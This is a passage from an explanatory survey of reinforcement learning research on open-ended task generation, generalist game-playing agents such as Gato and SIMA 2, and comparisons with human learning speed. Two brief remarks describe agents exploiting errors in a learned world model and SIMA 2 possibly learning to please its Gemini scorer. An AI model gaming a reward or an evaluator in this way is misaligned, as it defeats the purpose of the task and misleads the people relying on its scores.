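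Vintix II struggled with new kinds of robot-arm task, but it reached 85% of expert level on familiar tasks in which only the goal's position was new. Polubarov and colleagues cite other researchers who doubt that any agent could adapt to the new ML45 tasks without extra information about them.

Fast adaptation depends on assumptions about what new tasks will be like, and those assumptions can be wrong. In the example with two levers, suppose the right lever had been good in only 1% of training tasks. The Bayes-optimal policy for ten pulls would then never pull it. In a new family of tasks where the right lever is always good, that policy would earn 6 points when 9 were available. Laskin and colleagues observed a failure of this kind when they trained agents on bandits where the rewards were usually under odd-numbered levers, then tested them on bandits that favored even-numbered ones. RL²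 no longer learned the task, but Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as the hand-designed method it had imitated, which doesn't assume that some levers are more likely to be good than others.

AdA and DiscoRL show the same trade-off on a larger scale. AdA adapts within a few thousand steps, but only to tasks built from XLand's objects and rules. DiscoRL's rule works in very different games because it carries over so little specific knowledge, and each new agent still needs millions of steps.

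Failures on unfamiliar tasks also raise the break-even point. Suppose the meta-trained agent succeeds on a third of new tasks, roughly as RL² did in Meta-World, and has to be trained from scratch on the rest after wasting 10,000 steps on each. The average saving falls to about 3.3 million steps per task, so meta-training takes around 3,000 tasks to make up for its 10 billion steps. At a success rate of 1%, it takes about 111,000 tasks, and below 0.1% it never breaks even.

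## Training on an open-ended supply of tasks

Meta-trained agents adapt quickly only to tasks that resemble the ones they practised, so researchers have tried to keep widening the range of training tasks. In open-ended training, an algorithm keeps producing new tasks as the agent learns, ideally ones that it can't do yet but soon could. Researchers hope that the agent will keep gaining skills, and that these will eventually be broad enough for tasks outside its training.

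### What counts as open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term from the point of view of an observer. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as game levels or successive versions of an agent. The observer studies the first t of them and then predicts a later one, number T, with an expected error of ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

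- It is novel. For any t and any later T, there is an even later artifact T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T), so something less predictable is always on the way.
- It is learnable. Whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T), so seeing more artifacts always improves the prediction.

A television showing random static fails this test because its novelty runs out. The observer gradually learns how likely each pixel is to be bright, and after that no later screen is harder to predict than any other. Repeatedly switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of static may keep the screens surprising, but the system is then not learnable, because earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

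A fixed set of levels also runs out of novelty once the observer has learned them all, but a game with fixed rules can remain novel. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended because people could study its play and improve against it, and further training still produced strategies that surprised and beat them. Those strategies were all for Go, so a system can be open-ended without being general.

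Nobody can observe a system forever, so the definition also allows a time limit. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA, the agent that adapts to new tasks in XLand, was open-ended for about a month of training before its novelty began to level off.

### Terrains and walkers that develop together

An early attempt to build such a system was POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. It starts with a flat two-dimensional course and an untrained neural network that controls a two-legged walker. It then repeats three operations:

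1. POET creates new terrains by making random changes to existing ones, such as widening a gap or raising a stump. It keeps a terrain only if the walker assigned to it scores between 50 and 300, which removes courses that are too hard or too easy, and it favours terrains unlike earlier ones.
2. It trains each walker on its own terrain.
3. From time to time it tries the walkers on each other's terrains. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

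In one run of POET, a walker learned to shuffle across flat ground in a crouch. POET copied it to a terrain with stumps, where the copy eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the standing walker back to the flat ground, where further training raised its score to 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers directly on three of the hard terrains that POET had solved. A terrain counted as solved at 230 points, but the best of five attempts on each terrain scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to stop in front of obstacles. These comparisons favour POET, since the researchers chose the terrains from its successes. A fairer test compared three ordinary POET runs with three in which walkers never moved between terrains. The runs without these transfers solved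 no terrains in the hardest category.

Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores and produced several specialists instead of one general walker. POET could vary only gaps, stumps, steps and roughness, each up to a maximum, so it would eventually run out of new challenges. *Enhanced POET*, a 2020 follow-up, acknowledges that the original had trouble balancing creativity with optimization.

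### Setting tasks by regret

POET's score limits of 50 and 300 only make sense for this walker. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a more general way to find tasks of the right difficulty. For a policy π on a level θ, they define

regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

where U is the expected return, or total discounted reward, and π* is the best possible policy for that level. Suppose an agent in a maze earns 1 point for reaching the goal, minus 0.01 for each step it took, and nothing if it never arrives.

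| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room, goal 5 steps away | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Simple maze, goal 20 steps away | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Hard maze, goal 50 steps away | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A level designer that minimized the agent's return would not favor the mazes over the level with the walled-off goal, from which the agent learns nothing. A designer that maximizes regret picks the simple maze, the easiest level that the agent fails. Once the agent learns to solve it, the hard maze has the highest regret.

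The best possible policy is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimated regret with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks: an adversary that designs levels and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, that attempt them. The adversary and antagonist receive the estimated regret as reward, which is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The protagonist receives the negative of this. Both agents get zero return on an impossible level, so the adversary gains nothing by building one. But the estimated regret is also zero on a solvable level that neither agent can solve yet.

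If training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the protagonist minimizes its worst-case regret. It can then solve every solvable level the adversary can build, provided that a single policy could solve them all and that successes score sufficiently higher than failures. But training may never reach an equilibrium, and the guarantee doesn't cover levels the adversary can't build.

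In tests on mazes designed by people, agents trained with PAIRED solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against an adversary that minimized their return solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random levels solved neither. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts across five training runs. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) later improved PAIRED, partly by encouraging more varied behaviour, so that it performed about as well as methods that reuse old levels.

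### Reusing and editing levels

One such method is Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) introduced in *Prioritized Level Replay*. PLR doesn't design levels. It samples them from an existing generator and decides which ones the agent should play again. It scores each level by the average size of the value function's errors there, on the theory that these errors are largest when the agent succeeds only some of the time. The probability of replaying a level is

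P = (1 − ρ) · P_score + ρ · P_stale

where P_score favours levels with high scores, P_stale favours levels that the agent hasn't played recently, and ρ sets the balance. For example, suppose PLR weights three levels by 1, 1/2 and 1/3 according to their rank, which makes P_score 55%, 27% and 18%. If the agent last played them 10, 10 and 80 episodes ago, P_stale is 10%, 10% and 80%. With ρ = 0.1, the final probabilities are 50%, 26% and 24%.

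Jiang and colleagues trained agents for 25 million steps on 200 levels of each ProcGen game. Compared with choosing training levels at random, PLR improved scores on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 games. Combined with a data augmentation method, it raised the average test score by more than 76% over standard training. PLR also improved sample efficiency. One weakness is that PLR could keep replaying a level with random rewards, because the errors would stay large even when the agent had nothing more to learn from it.

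The original PLR had no guarantee like PAIRED's. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) added one by restricting training to replayed levels. The agent still plays new levels, but only to score them.

PLR finds levels by random sampling, and good ones become harder to find as the agent improves. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which also edits the levels it has saved. After the agent trains on a level, ACCEL makes a few random changes, such as adding or removing walls, and keeps the new version if its estimated regret is high. Starting from empty rooms, it built complicated mazes this way. On mazes far larger than any in training, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time and PLR's 25%, while the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a rule that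 works in connected mazes of any size.

ACCEL also trained a single walker on POET's kind of terrain. It generated levels of comparable difficulty using far fewer samples than POET, although Parker-Holder and colleagues give the figure as under 0.05% of POET's samples in one place and under 0.5% in another. The walker solved only 12% of new terrains in the hardest category, compared with 1% for PLR. POET's specialists could do better on their own courses, but they probably would not cope with the full range.

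### Held-out games in XLand

Mazes and walkers test a narrow set of skills. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's attempt to cover a broader set with the first version of XLand, the 3D world where AdA later trained. A goal in XLand might be to hold a purple sphere while staying out of another player's sight. The agent receives its goal as an input but can't observe its reward.

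Before training on a candidate task, the agent attempted it ten times, and the system discarded tasks that looked too easy or too hard. The thresholds for discarding tasks changed during training. Five generations of agents trained in sequence, and each new generation started by imitating the best agent from the previous one. In a separate comparison, removing the task selection lowered the agent's 10th-percentile score, which measures performance on its weaker tasks, by about 65%.

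The final agent earned some reward on 95% of 11,746 held-out tasks, and people couldn't do the rest either. This is an easy standard to meet, since an agent earns some reward if it meets the goal for just one of the 900 steps. The agent's median score was 112% of a reference level based on other trained agents rather than people.

The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, some of them unlike anything the generator produced. In one, the agent had to reach a platform with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. It failed when it had to build several ramps. In another task it fell into a chasm and stayed there, probably because no training world had contained a place it couldn't escape from.

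Fine-tuning the agent for 100 million steps on hand-written tasks raised its reward by 340% on average, while training from scratch often failed completely. The fine-tuning took about 30 minutes of computing, equivalent to 154 days of play at the game's normal speed. Broad training helped the agent learn new tasks, but it still needed far more practice than a person would.

### Unseen physics puzzles in Kinetix

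Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetix*, trained agents on two-dimensional physics puzzles built from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one, but the agent might be controlling a car, a walking robot or a pinball machine. Random puzzles are mostly trivial or impossible, so the researchers selected them by learnability:

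learnability = p · (1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate. It is 0.25 for a puzzle the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 10% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves.

After 5 billion training steps, the researchers tested the agents on 74 hand-made puzzles. The agents solved most of the small puzzles and some of the medium ones without further training. Their performance on the large ones had improved slowly during training. In preliminary experiments, training with PLR or ACCEL worked no better than training on random puzzles, so methods that work on mazes may not work when tasks are more diverse.

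Fine-tuning the general agent usually beat training from scratch. The clearest example was a puzzle called Car-Ramp, where a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed for a jump. An agent trained only on this puzzle never succeeded in a billion steps. The general agent succeeded about 5% of the time at first, and a small amount of fine-tuning made it reliable. Matthews and colleagues stress that this happened on only 2 of the 74 puzzles.

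The random generator could have produced any of the 74 puzzles. Because the generator never changed, Kinetix offers an enormous supply of tasks but not endless novelty.

### Tasks from language models and generated worlds

Some learnable tasks aren't worth learning. For example, an agent that can collect three apples could practise collecting four, then five, and score well on learnability each time. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to judge which tasks people would find interestingly different. The agent then concentrates on tasks that are both learnable and interesting (*SPADE*, 2026). In OMNI-EPIC (2024), the language model also writes the program for each simulated environment and its reward, so the designers don't have to list every possible feature in advance.

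CENIE, another 2024 method, measures a level's novelty by how unfamiliar its situations and actions are to the agent, without using a language model. *SPADE* reports that combining novelty and regret to choose levels worked well.

Language models can also set tasks for themselves. In Absolute Zero, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025), a model writes short programming problems and tries to solve them, and its answers are checked by running the code. The model gets no reward for proposing a problem that it always or never solves. Its scores on mathematics tests also rose, so the improvement transferred beyond the tasks it generated, but its earlier training had already included a great deal of mathematics. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the learnability score to select levels, because computing exact regret would require the best policy for each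 level.

DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates interactive worlds from text descriptions. These worlds run at 24 frames per second and stay consistent for a few minutes, and DeepMind has tested its game-playing agent SIMA in them. They could supply far more variety than XLand's blocks and ramps. But because Genie 3 is a learned world model, agents trained in it could come to rely on its errors, as agents did when trained in a learned model of Doom. Training also requires a way to judge success, and Hughes and colleagues suggest pairing generated worlds with learned reward models.

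Moufarek and Bolton also describe DeepMind's partnership with Fenris Creations, the studio behind EVE Online, a space game whose world has been made complicated by thousands of players trading, fighting and forming alliances in one shared universe since 2003. The research aims include learning new skills without forgetting old ones, remembering far more than a model's context can hold, and planning over weeks, months or years. The agents will start in an offline copy of the game and later move to EVE Frontier, where the rules can change. DeepMind hasn't reported any results for agents yet. Live players create much of the game's novelty, and the offline copy is separate from them, so the agents may have to create novelty themselves at first.

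### Whether the skills keep coming, and how far they carry

No experiment has shown an agent gaining new skills indefinitely. AdA levelled off after about a month, and POET would stop once it had solved every terrain it could build. A larger task space and a larger network both helped AdA, so they would delay the plateau, but that isn't evidence that they would prevent it. Environments written by language models aren't restricted to a fixed list of features, but the language model and the simulator still limit what these environments can contain.

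The evidence on tasks outside the generator is mixed. Agents seem to handle new arrangements of familiar parts much better than new parts. ACCEL's maze agents coped with much larger mazes made of the same walls and corridors. Its walkers, trained on terrain without stairs, succeeded on 73% of rough courses, 61% of courses with gaps and 44% of courses with stumps, but only 12% of courses with stairs. The XLand agent's improvised ramp and its fall into the chasm show the same unevenness.

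### The argument that reward is enough

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made a much broader claim in their 2021 paper "Reward is enough" (not the 2025 study of language models with the same title). They start from the premise that earning reward in a rich world takes many abilities. A squirrel that maximizes food has to recognize nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and mislead thieves. An agent that became good enough at maximizing one reward in such a world would therefore need perception, memory, planning and social skills, and nobody would have to train these separately. The four researchers also conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents in complex environments will in practice learn these abilities.

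The claim that reward is enough leaves open how much experience an agent needs. Squirrels inherit the results of millions of years of evolution, and an agent that needed as long to learn would be useless. Silver and colleagues reply that they offer no guarantee about sample efficiency. They accept that the speed of learning depends on the environment, the algorithm and any built-in knowledge, and that learning will fail in some environments. This makes their claim easier to defend but much less useful as a guide to building agents, because even if reward is enough in principle, sample efficiency could determine whether the approach works in practice.

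POET and Kinetix illustrate the problem. Training directly on hard terrain in POET or on Car-Ramp in Kinetix failed, but both became solvable after practice on other tasks, with the same reward for success. Even if a rich enough world contains easier tasks as well as hard ones, as Silver and colleagues could argue, an agent might meet them in an unhelpful order or too rarely to learn from them. Researchers developed methods like PAIRED and ACCEL because waiting for useful tasks to turn up by chance can take too long.

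## Demonstrations of single agents that play many games

Open-ended training gives an agent broad practice in environments made by one generator. Researchers can also train a single network to imitate recordings of skilled play from many existing games. This produces a generalist agent, which uses the same parameters for every game.

### How one network can serve many games

A Breakout agent takes in a screen and presses buttons, while a robot arm takes in joint angles and applies forces. Gato, a DeepMind agent that Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Generalist Agent*, handles both by turning everything into a single sequence of tokens. Each word piece and button press becomes a whole number. Joint angles and forces are continuous, so Gato squeezes them into a fixed range and sorts them into 1,024 bins. It cuts images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A transformer then predicts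 the next token, as a language model does, with the training loss

loss = −Σ m_i · log P(token i | all earlier tokens)

where m_i is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else the agent observes. Gato therefore learns which action comes next in the recordings, but not what the game will do in response, so it doesn't train a world model.

The network also needs to know which task it is doing. Gato receives a short recording of successful play as a prompt. Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, used written instructions instead. Their agent, SIMA 1, scores each possible action twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

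final score = score with instruction + λ · (score with instruction − score without)

Suppose the instruction is "open the map". The map key scores 1.0 with the instruction and 0 without it, while walking forward scores 1.5 with it and 2.0 without it. The agent would normally walk forward. With λ = 1, the map key's score becomes 2.0 and walking's becomes 1.0, so the agent opens the map.

Game players hold the same keys for long stretches. In the recordings behind ByteDance Seed's *Game-TARS* (2025), over 90% of actions repeat the one before, so a network trained to copy them can match most of them by repeating itself, without learning when to change. *Game-TARS* therefore weights each action by (1/2)^(k−1), where k is the number of steps in a row that the action has stayed the same. If a player walks forward for ten steps and then jumps, the jump's share of the total weight rises from 9% to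 33%.

### Gato

Gato trained on 604 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, image captioning and conversation. It scored more than halfway from random play to expert level on over 450 of them. The tasks were less varied than their number suggests, since 254 came from one set of 3D environments. On Atari, Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44, so training on many kinds of tasks made Gato considerably weaker at Atari.

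Gato itself did no reinforcement learning. It learned the simulated tasks by imitating recordings of the better episodes from specialist agents, which had learned those tasks separately. Its range of skills therefore depended on all the samples those specialists used.

To test transfer, Reed and colleagues held out four tasks and fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. Pretraining on all the data worked best for balancing a pole and for a robot assembly task. For a 3D apple-collecting task, pretraining on data from the same set of environments was enough. On the Atari game Boxing, a network with no pretraining seemed to do better than any pretrained one. These mixed results on four tasks are weak evidence that Gato's breadth helps it learn new tasks.

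Gato's best result was on a real robot arm. It had only seen the arm stack red blocks on blue ones. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. The transfer is impressive, but the two tasks are very similar.

### SIMA 1 and the game left out of training

SIMA 1 plays 3D games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim from the screen, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It learned entirely by imitating people, mostly on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out. On average it did 67% better than agents each trained on a single game, which is clear evidence of positive transfer between games.

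Abi Raad and colleagues also trained agents on all but one environment and tested them on the missing one. These agents nearly always beat a version that couldn't read instructions, but in some cases their vision networks had already trained on images from the missing environment. That wasn't true of Goat Simulator 3, where the agent did about as well as a specialist. The agent was better at common skills such as navigation, while the specialist was better at skills particular to the game. DeepMind had relatively little data from Goat Simulator 3, which probably made the specialist easier to match.

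In a separate test on No Man's Sky, SIMA 1 completed 34% of tasks and experienced players completed 60%.

### SIMA 2

The agent in *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) has the same controls but a very different core, built from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's language model. The model takes video of the game as input and outputs text, which a simple program converts into key presses, mouse movements, speech or private reasoning.

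Most of SIMA 2's training data was recorded human play from ten environments, seven of them commercial games. In some sessions, one person gave instructions and another carried them out, so that each instruction caused the actions that followed. A larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good recordings. The researchers also mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data to limit forgetting. Finally, they trained SIMA 2 by reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a starting point, an instruction and an automatic check for success.

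This training lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the original Gemini model, by 15% on competition mathematics and 20% on difficult science questions. Bolton and colleagues call these losses modest, but that seems to understate them.

SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in the games it trained on, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). SIMA 1's score comes from a new and harder set of tests, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* (2025). The people had experience with the games but often ran out of time, and some time limits were as short as three seconds. SIMA 2 came close to human performance at interacting with the world and handling objects, but was further behind in combat and gathering resources.

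The researchers kept two games out of training. ASKA is a survival game about building a Viking village, and MineDojo is a set of tasks in Minecraft. SIMA 2's success rate was over 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both. In MineDojo, SIMA 1 succeeded at only 2 of 50 types of task, while SIMA 2 succeeded at 26, though not on every attempt.

People who had never played these games completed about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of MineDojo tasks on their first attempts. Bolton and colleagues suggest that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a first-time player, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. They could only use first attempts because people learned the controls and the layout within two or three tasks and were then no longer beginners. SIMA 2 learns much more slowly, and this difference may be larger than the difference in scores.

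The two games were also partly familiar to SIMA 2. One of its training games, Valheim, is also a Viking survival game with gathering, crafting and building, and Gemini had learned a lot about Minecraft in pretraining. The Gunk, a dark, story-driven game about cleaning up a planet with a suction tool, differs more from the training games. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes, but a person told it what to do along the way.

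SIMA 2 still appears to be DeepMind's latest agent of this kind. In October 2026, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi announced *Genie 4*, the successor to the world generator Genie 3, while the company's website still featured SIMA 2.

### Learning a new game without human recordings

SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without any human play to copy. The loop has four steps:

1. A Gemini model looks at the current state of the game and proposes a task that the agent can probably do, such as gathering berries.
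2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The researchers had adjusted its instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of examples.
4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the loop starts again. The first model can see which skills are weak and propose more tasks that practise them.

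Bolton and colleagues began by testing the training without its first step, on a fixed set of tasks in ASKA. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for at least several hours.

The same Gemini scorer provided both the training signal and these results, so some of the gain could come from the agent learning what Gemini scores highly. A test of the full loop in ASKA is a better check. A person instructed the agent to work through the game's early stages, and within an hour it built a shelter, getting much further than SIMA 2 had before the extra practice. The researchers also ran the loop in city scenes from Genie 3. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in natural landscapes, where the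 agent hadn't practised.

The SIMA 2 experiment is evidence that a broad agent can teach itself a new game, but not that it does so sample-efficiently, because the results show progress by training round rather than by hours of play. The experiment also has no control agent that starts the loop without SIMA 2's earlier training, so it can't show how much that training speeds up learning.

### Other agents trained on recorded play

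Game-TARS, from the Chinese company ByteDance, also starts from a pretrained model that handles images and text. It uses the keyboard and mouse in every game, so recordings from different games have the same format. This shared format helped only with a lot of training data. With less than 10 billion tokens, it did no better in Minecraft than a format designed around on-screen menus and buttons. ByteDance trained the final model on over 500 billion tokens.

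ByteDance built a second agent for Genshin Impact, an open-world role-playing game, and described it in *Lumine* (2025). The agent completed the game's five-hour opening story at about human speed. Without further training, it also finished long missions in Wuthering Waves, which plays very much like Genshin Impact, and Honkai: Star Rail, which was made by Genshin Impact's studio.

*NitroGen* (2026) describes an agent that learned from public gameplay videos instead of specially recorded sessions, using software to work out which buttons the players had pressed. *Player-1* (2026) describes an agent trained on synthetic experience. When the researchers tested it in Watch Dogs 2, a commercial game it had never seen, it could walk through the streets, get into a car and drive.

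| Agent | Recorded play | Part played by reinforcement learning | Results on unseen games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | Human play in ten environments | Final training stage, then self-practice | 26 of 50 types of Minecraft task |
| Game-TARS | Over 20,000 hours | Minor | Close to first-time human players in 3D web games |
| Lumine | About 1,700 hours, from one game | None | Long missions in two similar games |
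| NitroGen | 40,000 hours of video, over 1,000 games | None | Up to 52% more success than training from scratch |
| Player-1 | Synthetic | A later training stage | Basic actions in Watch Dogs 2 |

The last column can't be used to rank the agents, because each team chose its own games and measure. NitroGen's 52% is its best case and is a relative gain, equivalent to going from 25% success to 38%. Game-TARS also beat GPT-5 and other leading models of 2025 at shooting games, but those models hadn't trained on game controls.

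Some newer projects use programs instead of human players to demonstrate games. *Apprentice* (2026) uses programmed experts to demonstrate nine games and judge the agent's individual steps. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) trains a small model on 150 hours of scripted play from Minecraft and Roblox and tests it on games that run on different engines, which is a stricter test than holding out another survival game.

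### Where the breadth comes from

These agents' ability to play many games comes from reinforcement learning, recorded play, pretraining on text and images, or a combination of these. Few experiments vary one source while keeping the others fixed.

SIMA 2 can follow instructions in French, German, Mandarin and emojis, although its gameplay data was in English, so this ability must come from Gemini's pretraining. But the knowledge a model gains from pretraining doesn't teach it how to move and act in a game. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

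To measure how much Gemini's pretraining contributes to SIMA 2, researchers would need to train an agent on the same recordings without it. Bolton and colleagues don't report such an agent. Comparing SIMA 2 with SIMA 1 doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the model, the data and the training method all changed. Abi Raad and colleagues ran a closer test on SIMA 1, replacing its pretrained vision networks with one trained from scratch. Performance fell overall, but the drop was statistically significant in only four of seven environments. In tests of Gato, pretraining on text and images alone helped with collecting apples, made no difference to balancing a pole, and hurt performance on the assembly task.

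The evidence for recorded play is better. SIMA 1 outperformed single-game agents and NitroGen outperformed training from scratch, which suggests that recordings of some games help with others. But SIMA 1's multi-game agent also had more recordings in total, so the variety of games may not explain all of its advantage. The benefit also seems to depend on the model. In Player-1, supervised training on synthetic play raised success in Minecraft from 7.8% to 23.4% for a model with 35 billion parameters, but only from 9.2% to 10.5% for one with 9 billion.

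The contribution of reinforcement learning has the least evidence. Bolton and colleagues compared SIMA 2 before and after reinforcement learning training on coding, mathematics and science, but not on games. The ASKA experiment isolates what trial and error added in one game, and the Genie 3 experiment shows some transfer from cities to countryside. NitroGen and Lumine can play many games, and neither was trained with reinforcement learning. So far, progress towards generalist game agents has come mainly from collecting more gameplay recordings, with little contribution from better sample efficiency.

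### Instructed tasks and whole games

When Google DeepMind (2024) announced SIMA 1, it said that the work wasn't about achieving high scores. Most tests give SIMA agents one short task at a time, such as chopping down a tree. A person playing a game also has to decide that wood is needed, remember the plan and notice when it has failed. DeepMind lists long tasks and a short memory among SIMA 2's main weaknesses.

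Developers also choose the games. DeepMind looked for open-world games in which the player moves through a 3D space, so success in them is weak evidence of skill at puzzle, strategy or card games. With collections such as AI GameStore, which adapts popular games for testing, the agent's developer does not choose the games.

AI agents can now finish a whole game by controlling it through code. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents a new world and one goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon at the end of the game. The agents divided up the work themselves and succeeded after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. They wrote code for Mineflayer, a software library that controls Minecraft characters, instead of pressing keys and steering by the screen. This spared them the precise movements that are difficult for SIMA 2. The game was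 also set to Easy difficulty, and people have written about Minecraft extensively. The run shows that general-purpose models can pursue a goal through thousands of steps in a familiar game, but not that they could do the same in a game nobody has described to them.

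## Comparisons with people on unfamiliar games

In 2017 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues published learning curves for people playing several Atari games for the first time. The players became good within minutes, while the best agents at the time needed hundreds of hours. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes, people started at a higher level if they had read the manual or watched a skilled player for two minutes, but an agent like DQN can't use either kind of help.

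Newer agents such as BBF and EfficientZero need much less play, but people still learn faster. Researchers have tried to find out how much of that speed comes from what people already know.

### Ladders, keys and objects

Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) built a simple platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and fetches a key to open a door. People finished it in about two minutes. The researchers then redrew the game to hide different kinds of cue. In one version, plain coloured squares replaced the ladders, enemies and key, so players couldn't guess what anything was for. In others, objects blended into the background, or things that behaved alike no longer looked alike.

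Hiding cues slowed people down greatly, to more than 20 minutes in the worst case. The most general knowledge helped them most: that a scene contains distinct objects, and that things that look the same behave the same. Recognizing a ladder or a key mattered less. A reinforcement learning agent learned most of the altered versions about as quickly as the original because it had never relied on these cues.

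Prior knowledge therefore accounts for a large part of the human advantage, perhaps a factor of ten in this game. It doesn't explain the whole advantage, because 20 minutes is still far less play than the agent needed. People also still had plenty of other knowledge they could use in the altered games, such as how to explore methodically.

### EMPA and rules as a program

In 2021 Tsividis and another group of colleagues built an agent that starts with this kind of general knowledge. They called it EMPA, for Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent. EMPA assumes that a game consists of objects of various types, that some of them may move or chase others, and that things happen when objects touch. It has to learn which rules apply in a particular game:

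1. It receives a list of the objects and their positions instead of pixels.
2. It uses Bayesian inference to judge which rules best explain what it has seen so far.
3. It explores by seeking out contact between objects when it doesn't yet know what the contact will do.
4. It runs the likeliest rules as a small program, simulates possible moves and picks a plan that should reach the goal.

Suppose a game has six types of object besides the player, and touching each type could kill the player, remove the object, push it or do nothing. That allows 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations of rules. If each type always behaves the same way, a player can find the right combination with six deliberate touches, one for each type. An agent that moves at random and waits for rewards would need far more steps to learn the same thing.

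EMPA learned about as quickly as people across 90 Atari-style games, usually within minutes of play, and it handled new levels. It had two important advantages. It didn't have to find the objects in an image, and it wrote its rules in much the same language that defined the games, so the correct rules were always among its options. EMPA's results show that human-speed learning is possible with the right assumptions, but not how an agent could manage in a game that breaks them.

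### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests learning in a wider range of games and gives the agent no list of objects or possible rules. The benchmark has 135 small games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The possible actions are five keys, an undo and a click on any cell, though a game may use only some of them. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. The games wait for each move, so reaction speed doesn't matter.

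The designers allowed only basic knowledge that Chollet considers innate, such as assumptions about objects and geometry. They ruled out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys, and the convention that green means "go".

The designers also tried to make every game new. To check a pair of games, they looked for a single program that could solve both. If it was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together, the games were probably too similar. They also tested levels with random play, which could succeed no more than once in 10,000 tries, although they were more lenient with the easy first levels.

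Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its annual contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so training on the public games should help only a little.

To check that people could solve the games, the foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidates. It kept only games that at least two of about ten people finished on their first attempt. ARC Prize therefore describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but this doesn't mean that everyone who tried a game finished it. In the public set, everyone who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 people finished another, according to the figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Across all 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded.

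### How the score works

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with people:

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the agent's number of actions. An agent that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. One that needs twice as many as the baseline scores 25%. Thinking, writing notes and running code don't count as actions. In official tests, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline, where the score would be only 4% anyway.

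Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a five-level game. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth (which scores 0.25) and never finishes the fifth. Its total score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 = 47%. A middling score can therefore mean that an agent finishes every level inefficiently, or that it plays the early levels well and then gets stuck.

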